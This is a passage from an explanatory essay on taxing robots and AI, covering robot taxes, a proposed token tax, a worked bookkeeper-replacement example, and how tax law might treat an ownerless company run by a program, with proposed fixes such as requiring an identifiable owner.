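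The imputed salary is hard to calculate. A spreadsheet does work that once took a room of clerks, and it isn't obvious whether it counts as a robot or how many salaries should be imputed to it. A robot tax also discourages investment that might make everyone richer. The European Parliament decided against one in the same 2017 resolution in which it suggested electronic personhood for robots. Making a robot itself liable for tax adds little as long as somebody owns it, because any tax that Harbor Bread's robot paid would come out of Harbor Bread's money.

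Oberson's worry about revenue is reasonable, though. Suppose Harbor Bread replaces a bookkeeper who earns $60,000 with an AI service that costs $10,000, and she finds no other job. The federal government loses about $14,200 in income and payroll taxes. Harbor Bread's profit rises by about $54,600, and at 21% it owes about $11,500 more in tax, which replaces most of the lost revenue. A company that paid 10.4%, the average that ITEP found for large companies in 2025, would owe only about $5,700 more. On these figures, collecting the existing corporate tax in full would recover much of the revenue that a robot tax is meant to replace.

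Recent American proposals don't depend on legal personality either. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested a "token tax", named after the units of text that AI companies charge for. It might take 3% of what an AI company earns each time someone uses its model, or $300 on Harbor Bread's $10,000 bill. That October Senator Bernie Sanders published a report calling for a robot tax on large companies that replace workers. A token tax would be much easier to calculate than a robot tax, but it would miss a firm that ran a downloaded model on its own computers, since there would be no sale to tax.

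A company with no human owner would be a harder case. Tax law hasn't had to deal with one, so what follows is inference. Federal rules classify an LLC by whether it has one owner or several, and they don't provide for none. Pass-through taxation can't work, because there is nobody to report the profit. The tax authorities would most likely treat Bayern's company as a corporation and charge it 21%. Because it would never pay a dividend, the total tax on $100 of profit would be $21, compared with up to $39.80 for an ordinary corporation and its shareholders together.

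Some of the money could still be subject to personal tax, since any human the program hired would owe tax on her wages. But the program could keep reinvesting indefinitely, and it would leave no estate to tax. The two penalty taxes on companies that keep too much profit probably wouldn't apply either, since both depend on the company having shareholders.

The company might leave the United States. It would have no staff to move and no owner whose home country could tax them on its profits, so it could reincorporate wherever tax was lowest. A formula that divided its profits among countries by payroll would assign none to any country, but one based only on sales would still work because it would use the customers' locations.

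Congress could close most of these gaps by treating the company's founder as its owner for tax purposes, as it already does with people who keep control of a trust they created. This wouldn't work once the founder had died or couldn't be found. It would be simpler to require every company to have an identifiable owner, as Delaware's draft does, which would also give the injured cyclist someone to look for.
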